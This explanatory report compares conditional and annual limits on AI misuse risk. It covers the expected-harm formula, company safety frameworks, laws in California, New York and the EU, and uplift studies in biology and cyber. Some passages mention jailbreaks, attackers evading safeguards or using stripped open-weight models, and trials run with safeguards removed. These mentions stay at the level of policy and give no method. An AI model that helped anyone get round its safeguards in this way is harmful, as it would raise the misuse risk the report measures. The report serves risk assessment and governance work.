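# Limits on AI misuse risk: risk given an attempt versus risk overall

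## What does it mean to state misuse risk given an attempt, or without that condition?

AI misuse risk is the risk that people use an AI system to cause deliberate harm, such as a terrorist getting help to make a pathogen or a criminal gang getting help to break into a company's network. Developers of the most capable systems, legislators and researchers have proposed limits on that risk. Some limits apply to the chance that a person who tries will succeed, while others apply to the harm that society should expect over a year, which also depends on how many people try.

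Suppose that 1% of attacks of a certain kind succeed without AI, and 5% succeed with the help of an AI system. These percentages are the risk given an attempt, and they hold whether a thousand people try each year or almost nobody does. If two groups try each year, expected successes rise from 0.02 to 0.10 a year, or from about one every fifty years to one every ten. Calculating this yearly figure also requires the number of attempts, which is usually the hardest fact to find out.

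### Attempts, success and harm

An attempt is a deliberate effort by a person or group to cause serious harm, counted from a stated minimum of work. Without some minimum, everyone who ever typed an ugly question into a chatbot would count. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, who worked through how a hypothetical developer might argue that its safeguards keep misuse low, set the minimum at more than two weeks of work. (The choice moves the success rate too, since a looser definition lets in people who were never going to get anywhere.)

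The attempt rate, N, is the number of attempts per year, in the whole world or by a stated type of actor. The success rate, p, is the probability that one attempt succeeds. The harm per success, h, is the average number of deaths, or amount of damage, that one successful attempt causes. Their product is the expected harm, meaning the average harm per year:

expected harm = N × p × h

If each success in the made-up case killed 1,000 people, expected deaths would rise from 20 a year to 100 a year. In most years nobody would die, and in a rare year 1,000 people would.

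*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applies this product to each route by which an attacker could do harm, then adds up the results. Earlier work on terrorism used the same idea. *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (Willis, Morral and colleagues, 2005) recommended that the US Department of Homeland Security define terrorism risk as expected annual consequences. The literature on terrorism generally treats risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence, according to *Danger Zone*, a Combating Terrorism Center review of more than 60 articles and reports. These correspond roughly to N, p and h.

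Researchers often break the factors down further. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, split the attempt rate into the number of actors and the attempts each makes in a year, because AI could change the two for different reasons. A stronger incentive to attack brings in more actors, while faster work lets each actor attack more often. They calculate the success rate by multiplying the probabilities of all the necessary steps, each given that the earlier steps worked. Suppose an attack has five such steps and an unaided attacker has a 40% chance of getting through each. The attack then succeeds about 1% of the time. If AI raises the chance at every step to 55%, the attack succeeds about 5% of the time. So the fivefold gain in the made-up case could come from help that looks fairly modest at any single step.

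A person who sets a limit may care less about the average than about whether a disaster happens at all in a given year. Suppose that attempts arrive at random, at an average rate of N a year, and that each succeeds or fails independently of the others. The number of successes in a year then follows a Poisson distribution (the standard description of independent events that occur at a steady average rate) with mean N × p. The chance of no success is exp(−N × p), so

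probability of at least one success in a year = 1 − exp(−N × p)

When N × p is small, this is very close to N × p itself. The two separate once successes become common. Here is the same rise in the success rate, from 1% to 5%, at three attempt rates:

| Attempts per year | Expected successes per year, without and with AI | Chance of at least one success in a year, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|
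| 0.02 (one every fifty years) | 0.0002 and 0.001 | 0.02% and 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.02 and 0.10 | 2.0% and 9.5% |
| 200 | 2 and 10 | 86% and over 99.9% |

At 200 attempts a year, a rate closer to ordinary cybercrime than to biological terrorism, the yearly probability of at least one success is already so high without AI that it can barely rise, even though AI adds eight successes a year. A limit on that probability makes sense for rare catastrophes, but a limit on expected harm is more useful for frequent crimes.

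The exponential formula also assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently, which may not be true. If many attackers rely on the same jailbreak (a trick that gets an AI system to ignore its safeguards), their successes will cluster. The expected number of successes stays at N × p, but the chance of at least one falls below the formula's value, and years with any successes have more of them on average.

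### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is the change in the success rate when the actor has the AI system, measured against a baseline without it. In the made-up case, the uplift is a ratio of 5, or a rise of 4 percentage points. Researchers estimate it with uplift studies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces a developer's definition of these studies as controlled trials that compare the abilities of a group that has the model with those of a group that does not.

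A ratio alone doesn't show how much risk was added. Rises from 1% to 5% and from 0.01% to 0.05% are both fivefold, but at two attempts a year the first adds 0.08 expected successes a year and the second adds 0.0008. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out that 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. They conclude that a limit on added risk should use absolute terms.

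Small ratios can matter a great deal for the same reason. Anterola and colleagues put the current cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, based on a composite estimate with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AI multiplied the success rate of all those crimes by 1.01 and nothing else changed, damage would rise by about $5 billion a year, but no uplift study of practical size would detect a ratio that small.

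A rise of four percentage points in the success rate means 0.04 extra successes per attempt, whatever the starting rate, but the reader still has to multiply by the number of attempts to get the total number of extra successes.

Uplift also depends on the baseline. Koessler and colleagues note that it is often unclear whether the baseline should include existing AI systems, and if so whose. Suppose an attacker succeeds 1% of the time with no AI, 4% with systems already on the market and 5% with a new one. The new system multiplies the attacker's chance of success by 5 compared with no AI, but by only 1.25 compared with existing systems. Neither baseline is obviously wrong, but Koessler and colleagues worry that if each company also includes the systems it expects from competitors in its baseline, each could behave recklessly partly because it assumes the others will.

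### Splitting a change in harm into its parts

AI can change how many people try as well as how often they succeed. Write N0 and p0 for the baseline attempt rate and success rate, and ΔN and Δp for the changes that AI brings. If harm per success stays fixed, then

change in expected harm = h × (N0 × Δp + ΔN × p0 + ΔN × Δp)

The term N0 × Δp covers the extra successes among people who would have tried anyway. ΔN × p0 covers the successes newcomers would have at the old rate, and ΔN × Δp covers the extra successes they have because of AI.

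In the made-up case, with 1,000 deaths per success, if AI raises attempts from two a year to three, expected deaths rise by 130 a year. People who would have tried anyway account for 80 of these, newcomers at the old success rate for 10, and the joint term for 40. An uplift study can inform Δp, and its control group can inform p0. Combining Δp with an estimate of the present attempt rate gives the 80. The other 50 depend on the number of newcomers, and a trial that recruits volunteers and asks them to try can't show who would have tried without being asked.

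Even the figure of 130 depends on newcomers succeeding as often as everyone else, and they may well be less capable. If the one newcomer a year succeeds only 2% of the time, the increase is 100 expected deaths.

Ratios give another way to divide the change. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) compares attacks with and without AI, calling the ratio of success probabilities "efficacy uplift" and the ratio of the number of attacks "volume uplift". Here efficacy uplift is 5 and volume uplift is 1.5, so expected harm rises by a factor of 7.5. The logarithms of the two ratios add, so there is no joint term, and about 80% of the change on a logarithmic scale comes from efficacy and 20% from volume. The paper in effect apportions the increase this way in each of its nine cyber scenarios. In the split by deaths, the old attackers'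 better success rate accounts for 62% and the joint term for 31%. Readers should therefore check which method produced a claim that "most of the added risk" comes from one factor.

Harm per success can also change, for instance if AI lets a ransomware gang (criminals who lock up a victim's files and demand payment) attack larger companies. Anterola and colleagues' general formula allows for this, but their main calculations hold h fixed.

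N and p may also be linked. The 2025 cyber study mentions that attackers may be more inclined to try a method once they hear it works. The companion methodology paper leaves this link out of its model, an acknowledged simplification. A yearly figure calculated from a measured Δp and today's attempt rate will therefore probably be too low where the link is strong.

### What a conditional figure takes for granted

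A success rate given an attempt, such as 5%, also depends on who makes the attempt, how much time and money they have, and what safeguards they face.

Clymer and colleagues state their conditions in unusual detail. Their attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. They treat the chance of success as a function of the time a novice invests, then average it over a distribution of how much time novices are willing to invest to get the success rate. More patient attackers would therefore have a higher success rate with the same AI system.

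The chance of success over time is plotted separately for a world without the AI assistant, one with an unguarded assistant and one with a guarded assistant. Safeguards are modelled as a delay. If a novice would have reached a given chance of success after ten weeks with the unguarded assistant, and evading the safeguards takes six weeks, reaching the same chance with the guarded one takes sixteen weeks, and some novices will have given up by then.

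To get an annual risk, Clymer and colleagues multiply the average success rate by the expected number of attempts and the damage per success. But they assume the same number of attempts per year whether or not the assistant is available (ΔN = 0 in the notation above), so their estimate leaves out people who would make an attempt only because of it. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative.

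Other researchers account for safeguards elsewhere in their estimates. Anterola and colleagues apply a single multiplier to all AI-assisted harm. It is 1 for a model that the public can reach through an online interface, less than 1 for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 for open weights, which anyone can download and strip of protections. The cyber study by Murray and colleagues assumes that attackers have complete access to the system's dangerous capabilities, either by getting around the safeguards or by using a modified open model. All of these quantities are reasonable to estimate, but readers cannot compare the results without adjusting for how each estimate treats safeguards.

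According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), developers' safety frameworks largely require that participants in studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons be non-experts and that the uplift be "material". Material uplift is statistically significant and of meaningful size. A result for non-experts doesn't directly apply to a trained microbiologist, whose baseline is higher and whose gain could be larger or smaller.

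Converting a conditional figure to a yearly one therefore requires N to count only attempts by the type of actor that p describes. Multiplying a novice's success rate by a count of attempts that includes state weapons programmes gives a number that applies to neither group. If there are several types of actor, the sound procedure is to compute N × p × h for each and add the results.

### Why the difference matters to whoever sets the limit

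A conditional limit caps the success rate, or the uplift, given that someone makes an attempt. An unconditional limit caps the probability or expected amount of harm per year, taking into account how often people make attempts. These limits overlap with two common terms in AI policy. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer commits to added safeguards. A risk threshold is a stated level of likelihood and severity of harm that a developer must not exceed. For example, Koessler and colleagues cite the British nuclear regulator, which treats a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable.

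Suppose a regulator caps the success rate of misuse attempts at 5%. With two attempts a year, the cap permits an average of 0.1 successes a year; with 200, it permits ten. The regulator can check compliance with something like a controlled trial but cannot tell from the cap alone how much harm the public will bear. Capping expected harm instead makes the public's exposure explicit, but someone has to estimate the attempt rate before anyone can say whether an AI system complies. The regulator also has to choose a period over which to count harm. Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months may suit the business cycle but point out that developing a biological weapon may take several years, so harm from an attempt that begins this year could fall outside the window.

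Companies know what their systems can do and how customers use them, while governments hold the intelligence on how many malicious actors there are and what they want. A company can therefore test a limit on risk given an attempt largely on its own, but to test a limit on overall risk it must get information from a government or guess.

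## Which formulation do company frameworks, laws and researchers' proposals use?

Most limits AI companies have set on misuse are conditional, in that they concern what a system can do or how much it would help a certain kind of person who is already trying to misuse it. The laws of California and New York start from the size of the harm instead, and some researchers have proposed limits on yearly risk.

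The companies' preference partly reflects what they promised. At a 2024 summit in South Korea, 16 of them promised to publish thresholds at which they would consider severe risks intolerable without adequate mitigation. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies could base these thresholds on model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which they deploy a system. Most chose capabilities, which a company can test on its own. According to Anterola and colleagues, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found capability thresholds in 9 of 12 published safety policies.

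### The wording of company thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a system at the High level, and at the Critical level it also requires them during development. In biology and chemistry, a system reaches High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the assistance is judged against what novices could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A system reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel threat without human intervention.

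In cybersecurity, High covers a system that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. Critical covers a system that can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human intervention, or one that can devise and carry out new attack strategies given only a high-level goal.

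This wording dates from April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would "evolve" the framework, but the changes it described concern monitoring, alignment and security during training. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, it applied the existing Critical cyber threshold to a model for the first time. Its reason was that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI could reach this finding about ability without estimating how many people would use Astra for attacks.

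The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* effective from 8 July 2026 has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The threshold for non-novel weapons covers systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns those that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. It covers AI systems that can replace the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. In Anthropic's test case, a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs could use the system to get from design to deployment. With only the best AI models of 2023, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. According to the version history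 in Anthropic (2026), the company revised this threshold in May 2026 to track the threat more closely.

Anthropic has no threshold for cyber misuse. Anterola and colleagues report that an earlier version of its policy listed destructive cyberattacks as a possible concern but set no threshold, and that the February 2026 version dropped the category.

Google DeepMind is the main exception to the pattern. In version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, the cyber threshold covers a system that gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues, who quote this wording, classify the threshold as outcome-based and note that its baseline is a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind's threshold for biological and similar weapons also combines uplift with expected harm, but it refers to uplift "in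 reference scenarios".

| Company wording | Does it take an attempt as given? | Does it count how many might try? | Baseline | What it states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology, High | Yes, by a novice | No | Tools of 2021 | Capability to give uplift |
| OpenAI, biology, Critical | Yes, by an expert, or by whoever operates the automated version | No | None in the threshold itself | Capability |
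| OpenAI, cyber, High | Yes, by existing attackers | No | "Existing bottlenecks", undated | Capability |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Yes, by whoever sets the goal | No | None in the threshold itself | Capability |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Yes, by people with basic training | No | None stated | Capability to give uplift |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Yes, by a well-resourced team | No | Best AI models of 2023 | Capability to replace experts |
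| Anthropic, recommended industry test | No | Implicitly, without a figure | Implied: no use of the product or stolen model | Change in probability |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Unclear | Implicitly, if the harm is annual | No generative AI | Uplift and expected harm |

A system could cross any of the first six thresholds in the table even if there were no terrorists or criminals, because it qualifies if it would help a novice who attempted misuse.

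The companies may nonetheless have considered the number of potential attackers when they chose whom to protect against. Far more people have an undergraduate science degree than have world-class expertise in pathogen design, so helping the larger group could matter more even if each member remained unlikely to succeed. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons covers far fewer potential attackers, but the harm it describes is much greater. This is a crude way to bring N and h into a limit on capability, and the number of people with a degree is a poor guide to the number who want to kill strangers.

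### Baselines fixed in the past

OpenAI and Anthropic each use a past year as the baseline for at least one threshold. This avoids the problem Koessler and colleagues raised, that the baseline rises whenever a competitor releases a stronger system. In the earlier made-up case, the new system still has a fivefold effect compared with the tools of 2021, however many similar systems are on sale.

A fixed baseline has practical drawbacks, though. Researchers who want to test against the tools of 2021 must keep the control group away from AI systems its members would ordinarily use. And once one system crosses the threshold, every later system of similar ability crosses it too, so the comparison no longer measures how much the latest release adds.

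OpenAI's cyber thresholds specify no counterfactual, as Anterola and colleagues record, but OpenAI applies a broader condition when it decides which kinds of capability to track. The harmful outcome must be "net new", meaning that people could not already cause it at the same scale, at the same cost or with the same type of attacker using existing tools, such as those of 2021. Cyber therefore has a baseline, but OpenAI uses it to choose the category, not to decide when a model reaches High or Critical.

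Anthropic distinguishes absolute from marginal risk, which is separate from the distinction between conditional and unconditional risk. Anthropic uses "marginal risk" to mean the risk from its systems after allowing for the risks that other AI systems pose anyway. A 5% success rate is an absolute figure, but it is still conditional on an attempt. An extra 80 expected deaths a year is both marginal and unconditional. A company that has assessed "absolute risk" therefore may not have estimated an attempt rate.

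Before the third version of its policy, Anthropic committed to reducing the absolute risk from its models to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that if one company paused, less careful developers could set the pace. Anthropic must still analyse the absolute risk that remains after mitigation in its periodic risk reports. If it relies heavily on an argument about marginal risk to go ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate governance body) must approve the report.

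### Where likelihood enters company documents

OpenAI pairs each threshold with the risk that led it to draw the line there. For High in biology, the risk is a significant increase in the "likelihood and frequency" of biological or chemical terrorism by non-state actors. Frequency is a rate, so this claim is unconditional. Getting from the threshold to the claim requires an attempt rate, but OpenAI's table doesn't give one or define a significant increase. If there is one attempt every fifty years, raising novices' success rate from 1% to 5% makes successful attacks five times as frequent, but that is still one success every thousand years on average. Under OpenAI's wording, the system is at High whether or not that increase counts as significant.

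In the cyber category, OpenAI is mostly concerned with N, the number of attempts. Its reason for the High threshold is that AI could automate existing cyberattacks and increase their volume. A trial that measures only the success rate per attack would miss the added risk from a gang that can launch fifty attacks in the time it once needed for one. To estimate that risk, evaluators have to measure the labour each attack takes, and then someone has to judge how many more attacks the saved labour would produce.

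OpenAI comes closer to an unconditional judgement when it assesses safeguards. It evaluates the likelihood that severe harm "could actually occur" in deployment, using threat models that take the safeguards into account, and requires the safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. This definition sets a floor on h, but OpenAI publishes no maximum likelihood that an outsider could check.

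Anthropic recommends a test for the whole industry. For non-novel weapons, a developer should make a strong argument that individual users and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm", whether by using its products or by stealing the model. For novel weapons, the same test applies to threat actors generally. Anthropic expects to meet the test for non-novel weapons continuously but declines to guarantee it, and says it cannot commit unconditionally to the industry-wide recommendations.

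Unlike the two capability thresholds beside it, this test also depends on whether people try. Only someone who tries can cause a catastrophe by misuse, so a person's probability of causing one is their probability of trying multiplied by their probability of success if they try. Summed over everyone, this gives N × p. With the earlier fivefold efficacy uplift and 1.5-fold volume uplift, people become 7.5 times more likely on average to cause a catastrophe. A study with volunteers could reveal only the fivefold uplift.

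Anthropic doesn't give a number or a time period for "significantly". In a world of five billion adults who together make two attempts a year, an average adult's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe would rise from about 4 in a trillion to 20 in a trillion. The absolute change for one person is negligible, but the increase is fivefold, and society's chance of at least one success in a year goes from 2.0% to 9.5%. Anthropic presumably means either the ratio or the added risk to society, but these differ when attempts are very rare, because the ratio stays at five while society's added risk becomes tiny.

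Google DeepMind's "additional expected harm at severe scale" has a similar problem, made worse by the reference scenarios in its biological threshold. Take two attempts a year, 1,000 deaths per success and the same rise in the success rate:

- If the reference scenario assumes that somebody makes an attempt, the added expected harm is 40 deaths per attempt.
- If the harm is an annual average for the world, it is 80 deaths a year.
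- If "severe scale" describes the size of each event, any real increase in the chance of a 1,000-death attack might count.

A company that regards 1,000 deaths as severe would consider the threshold crossed only under the last interpretation. The words "expected harm" suggest an unconditional limit, but the threshold gives no period or amount, so it doesn't settle how large an uplift is enough to cross it.

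### Laws in California, New York and the European Union

Anterola and colleagues summarise the definition of catastrophic risk in California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act as a risk of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars in damage. The definition sets a minimum amount of harm but no maximum probability. It covers overall risk rather than risk given an attempt, since this kind of misuse risk partly depends on whether anyone tries, but it doesn't specify an attempt rate.

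The resulting duties leave developers to work out how to assess that risk. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, partly to meet the California law. It covers "foreseeable and material" risks, including those of contributing to more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of losses in a single incident. The framework uses "foreseeable" and "material" where a quantitative limit would use a number, so two careful assessors could agree that an attack has a 0.1% chance of happening in a year and disagree about whether the risk is material.

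The restriction to a single incident matters most for cybercrime. According to Anterola and colleagues, the FBI's internet crime centre received 859,532 complaints in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, or about $19,000 per complaint. If AI led to 10% more of these crimes with the same average loss, reported losses would rise by about $1.7 billion a year. But no single complaint would come near the legal minimum unless the courts treated a whole campaign as one incident. A limit on expected harm per year would therefore cover an increase that a definition based on single catastrophes leaves out.

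OpenAI's two documents also use very different minimum harms. The Preparedness Framework's minimum of thousands of casualties is dozens of times higher than the legal one, and its minimum of hundreds of billions of dollars is hundreds of times higher. Yet the middle of three risk tiers for biological and chemical weapons in the Frontier Governance Framework repeats the High threshold almost word for word, including the 2021 baseline, and the top tier repeats Critical. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation and the newer document as applying relevant parts of it to specific legal duties. If OpenAI had calculated its capability thresholds from an expected-harm limit, they would probably have changed with such a large change in the minimum harm. They didn't, which suggests that they rest mainly on judgements about which capabilities are dangerous.

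Anthropic instead uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning in its Responsible Scaling Policy, giving existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples, and deals with the statutory definitions in separate compliance documents. So the same phrase can refer to very different amounts of harm in a company's policy and in a law that applies to that company.

European law refers to probability more directly. Koessler and colleagues quote a provision of the EU AI Act that requires risk management for the most capable general-purpose models to consider the "severity and probability" of the risks. They also describe the act's initial filter, which classes a model as posing systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). This filter is meant to pick out models that need closer study and is not based on attempts or harm.

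The act's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can carry out that study. OpenAI publicly summarises its approach under the code in its Frontier Governance Framework. It identifies systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether to accept what remains. In its analysis, OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks and from biological and similar weapons. It makes these estimates "where appropriate and practicable" using risk tiers. The tiers describe what a system might do or help someone do, so even an analysis that must consider probability relies on descriptions of capability.

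A system belongs in the middle cyber tier if it gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" by removing bottlenecks to scaling attacks. This definition includes a type of actor missing from the Preparedness Framework's cyber threshold, but it doesn't estimate how many such organisations exist. When OpenAI decides whether to accept the remaining risk, it considers the scale and probability of harm and adds a safety margin. For example, it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out. That makes the classification more cautious, but the margin applies to the evidence about capability, not to how often people attack.

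METR (2025) offers developers a template, drawn mainly from the code's safety and security chapter, in which risk identification and risk tiers are separate steps. METR cautions that it does not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels. A developer who follows it would still have to decide how much risk to tolerate.

### Researchers' proposals

Koessler and colleagues define risk thresholds so that severity can refer either to the harm itself, such as deaths, or to an event that may lead to harm, such as a terrorist group acquiring a biological weapon. They note that the likelihood of such an event is usually easier to estimate, but that an acceptable level is harder to choose because some weapons will never harm anyone. OpenAI's levels describe abilities, so they are capability thresholds, although Koessler and colleagues note that OpenAI called them "risk thresholds" in 2023.

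Their main example is a rule that the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points. The rule limits the change in an unconditional probability, so it counts new criminals as well as existing ones, and its baseline is the situation without the system. It still needs to specify a time period and a level of damage high enough to be rare. At 200 attempts a year in the earlier table, the chance of at least one success is already 86% without AI, so it could never rise by more than 14 points, and a limit of 15 points would have no effect.

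In another of their examples, a company accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that "a malicious actor" acquires a biological weapon with instructions from its system. This wording leaves unclear whether the figure is the risk given an attempt or the risk overall. If it means 0.01 percentage points for each actor who tries, 200 attempts a year would add 0.02 expected successes a year. If it means the chance that any actor succeeds in a year, the added risk is 0.01 percentage points, however many try. The first interpretation allows roughly 200 times as much yearly risk as the second.

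Risk thresholds in other industries often fall between risk given an attempt and risk overall. Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation standard, under which the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. This limit is conditional on a flight, much as a success rate is conditional on an attempt. If airlines flew 50 million hours a year, it would allow an average of 0.05 such failures a year. Regulators can count flight-hours, but they can't count attempts to build weapons in the same way because the people who make them don't report them.

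A threshold can also have several pairs of likelihood and severity, an approach that Koessler and colleagues describe as much more common among regulators, at least for fatalities. A regulator might tolerate an accident with ten deaths once a century and one with a thousand deaths only once in a million years. A limit on average harm would miss the difference between frequent small accidents and rare large ones, because ten deaths every year and 10,000 deaths once every thousand years give the same expected harm. For misuse, several pairs would let a regulator set separate limits for frequent fraud and a rare pandemic.

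Anterola and colleagues come closest to an explicit rate. They propose that companies share a minimum threshold measured in additional expected harm per year, with the number of attempts as a separate term. Evaluators would convert evidence about capabilities into that unit for each way of releasing a system.

| Law or proposal | Does it take an attempt as given? | Does it count how many might try? | Baseline | What it states |
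|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | Implicitly, without a figure | Causal test: the model must materially contribute | Minimum harm, with no rate |
| EU AI Act, risk management duty | No | Implicitly, through probability | None in the quoted duty | Severity and probability, with no figure |
| OpenAI, middle biological tier under the EU code | Yes, by a novice | No | Tools of 2021 | Capability to give uplift |
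| Koessler and colleagues, cybercrime example | No | Implicitly | Situation without the system | Change in probability |
| Anterola and colleagues, common threshold | No | Yes, as a separate term | Harm without AI | Rate: added expected harm per year |

Anterola and colleagues think the translation is feasible for cyber risk, because OpenAI's High threshold and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same harm. They find no counterpart to OpenAI's Critical level at the other two companies. Even for cyber risk, they assume illustrative values for success rates, attack volumes and adjustments for release conditions. For biology, they conclude that there is too little evidence to support any numerical minimum, and use the formula to identify what is missing.

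## What do uplift studies say about success given an attempt?

Uplift studies are the closest researchers have come to measuring the success rate given an attempt. In biology, AI systems have helped novices a great deal with questions and written plans, but much less with laboratory work. In cybersecurity, the best public proxy, according to Anterola and colleagues, comes from AI agents that attack a simulated company network on their own. Each result is specific to the people, tasks and conditions studied, so a regulator can't use any of them directly as p in a yearly estimate.

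### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest public trial of hands-on work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked without human guidance on five laboratory tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

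The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

The interval is that wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) had predicted 12% and 27%. At the observed baseline rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, so its finding of no significant difference is weak evidence that AI had no effect.

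Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. It estimates that the success rate on a typical task is about 1.42 times as high with AI, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. For the core sequence of tasks, rather than a single task, the ratio is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. They ran this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it less reliable than the outcome they registered in advance.

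Other measures also slightly favoured the AI group. On the first core task, growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Someone who gets further in eight weeks may be more likely to finish in a year, but the trial was too short to test this.

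AI may not have helped more partly because people learn some laboratory skills better from a demonstration than from text, as Hong and colleagues suggest. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. The models also often gave wrong advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports this from a reanalysis of the participants' conversations for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND. It also found that models from 2026 advise more accurately, so a repeat of the trial with current systems could well find a larger effect. But the reanalysis didn't test whether people do better with the newer models' advice, and the 2025 participants also struggled to get accurate answers from the models they had.

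### Written plans and computer tasks

Earlier studies mostly tested planning. In RAND's 2024 red-team study, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had people play the attacker to test whether AI helped them plan a biological attack, and a panel of experts judged the plans. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* concludes that the controlled studies done after the first warnings found limited evidence that AI helped substantially more than the internet.

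A newer study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found a large uplift. In it, 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers had scores from experts with the internet but no AI on four task sets, and novices with AI beat them on three.

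Both studies used models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so a newer generation of AI can't explain why one found a fourfold gain and the other no clear gain. Safeguards can't explain it either. Hong and colleagues had the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous exchanges) switched off, while participants in the computer study faced the models' ordinary safeguards, and 89.6% of them still reported little difficulty getting the information. The main difference is that one study tested work on a computer and the other tested work in a laboratory. A successful attacker needs correct answers about procedures, but the laboratory trial suggests that for most novices getting them isn't the hardest part.

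Anthropic has run its own trials and, unusually, published the results it would treat as warning signs. The system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a report issued with the models, describes groups of 8 to 10 people who had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The average score was 25% in the control group, 42% with Sonnet 4 and 63% with Opus 4, an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4.

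Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk and that 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, but close enough that Anthropic could not rule out the need for stronger protections, and it released the model with them.

A rough calculation supports that caution. Anthropic reports a margin of 13 points either way on the Opus 4 and control scores. If that margin is the spread between individual participants, and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.8 to 3.6. If it is the standard error of each average, the interval runs from about 0.8 to 7.5. Both intervals include 2.8, so the trial could not show whether the true ratio was above or below it.

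The two lines are also hard to interpret. Ho and Berg (2025) point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that five times a control score of 25% is 125%, which makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%. Anthropic's alternative signal, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, has the same problem if it means 80 percentage points, since it would require a score of 105%.

A ratio of scores is different from a ratio of success rates. Every participant in the Claude 4 trial made at least one error that Anthropic classed as a critical failure. If such an error would make a real attempt fail, and nobody corrected it, the success rate would be zero in both groups and the ratio of success rates would be undefined, even though the better group scored 63%.

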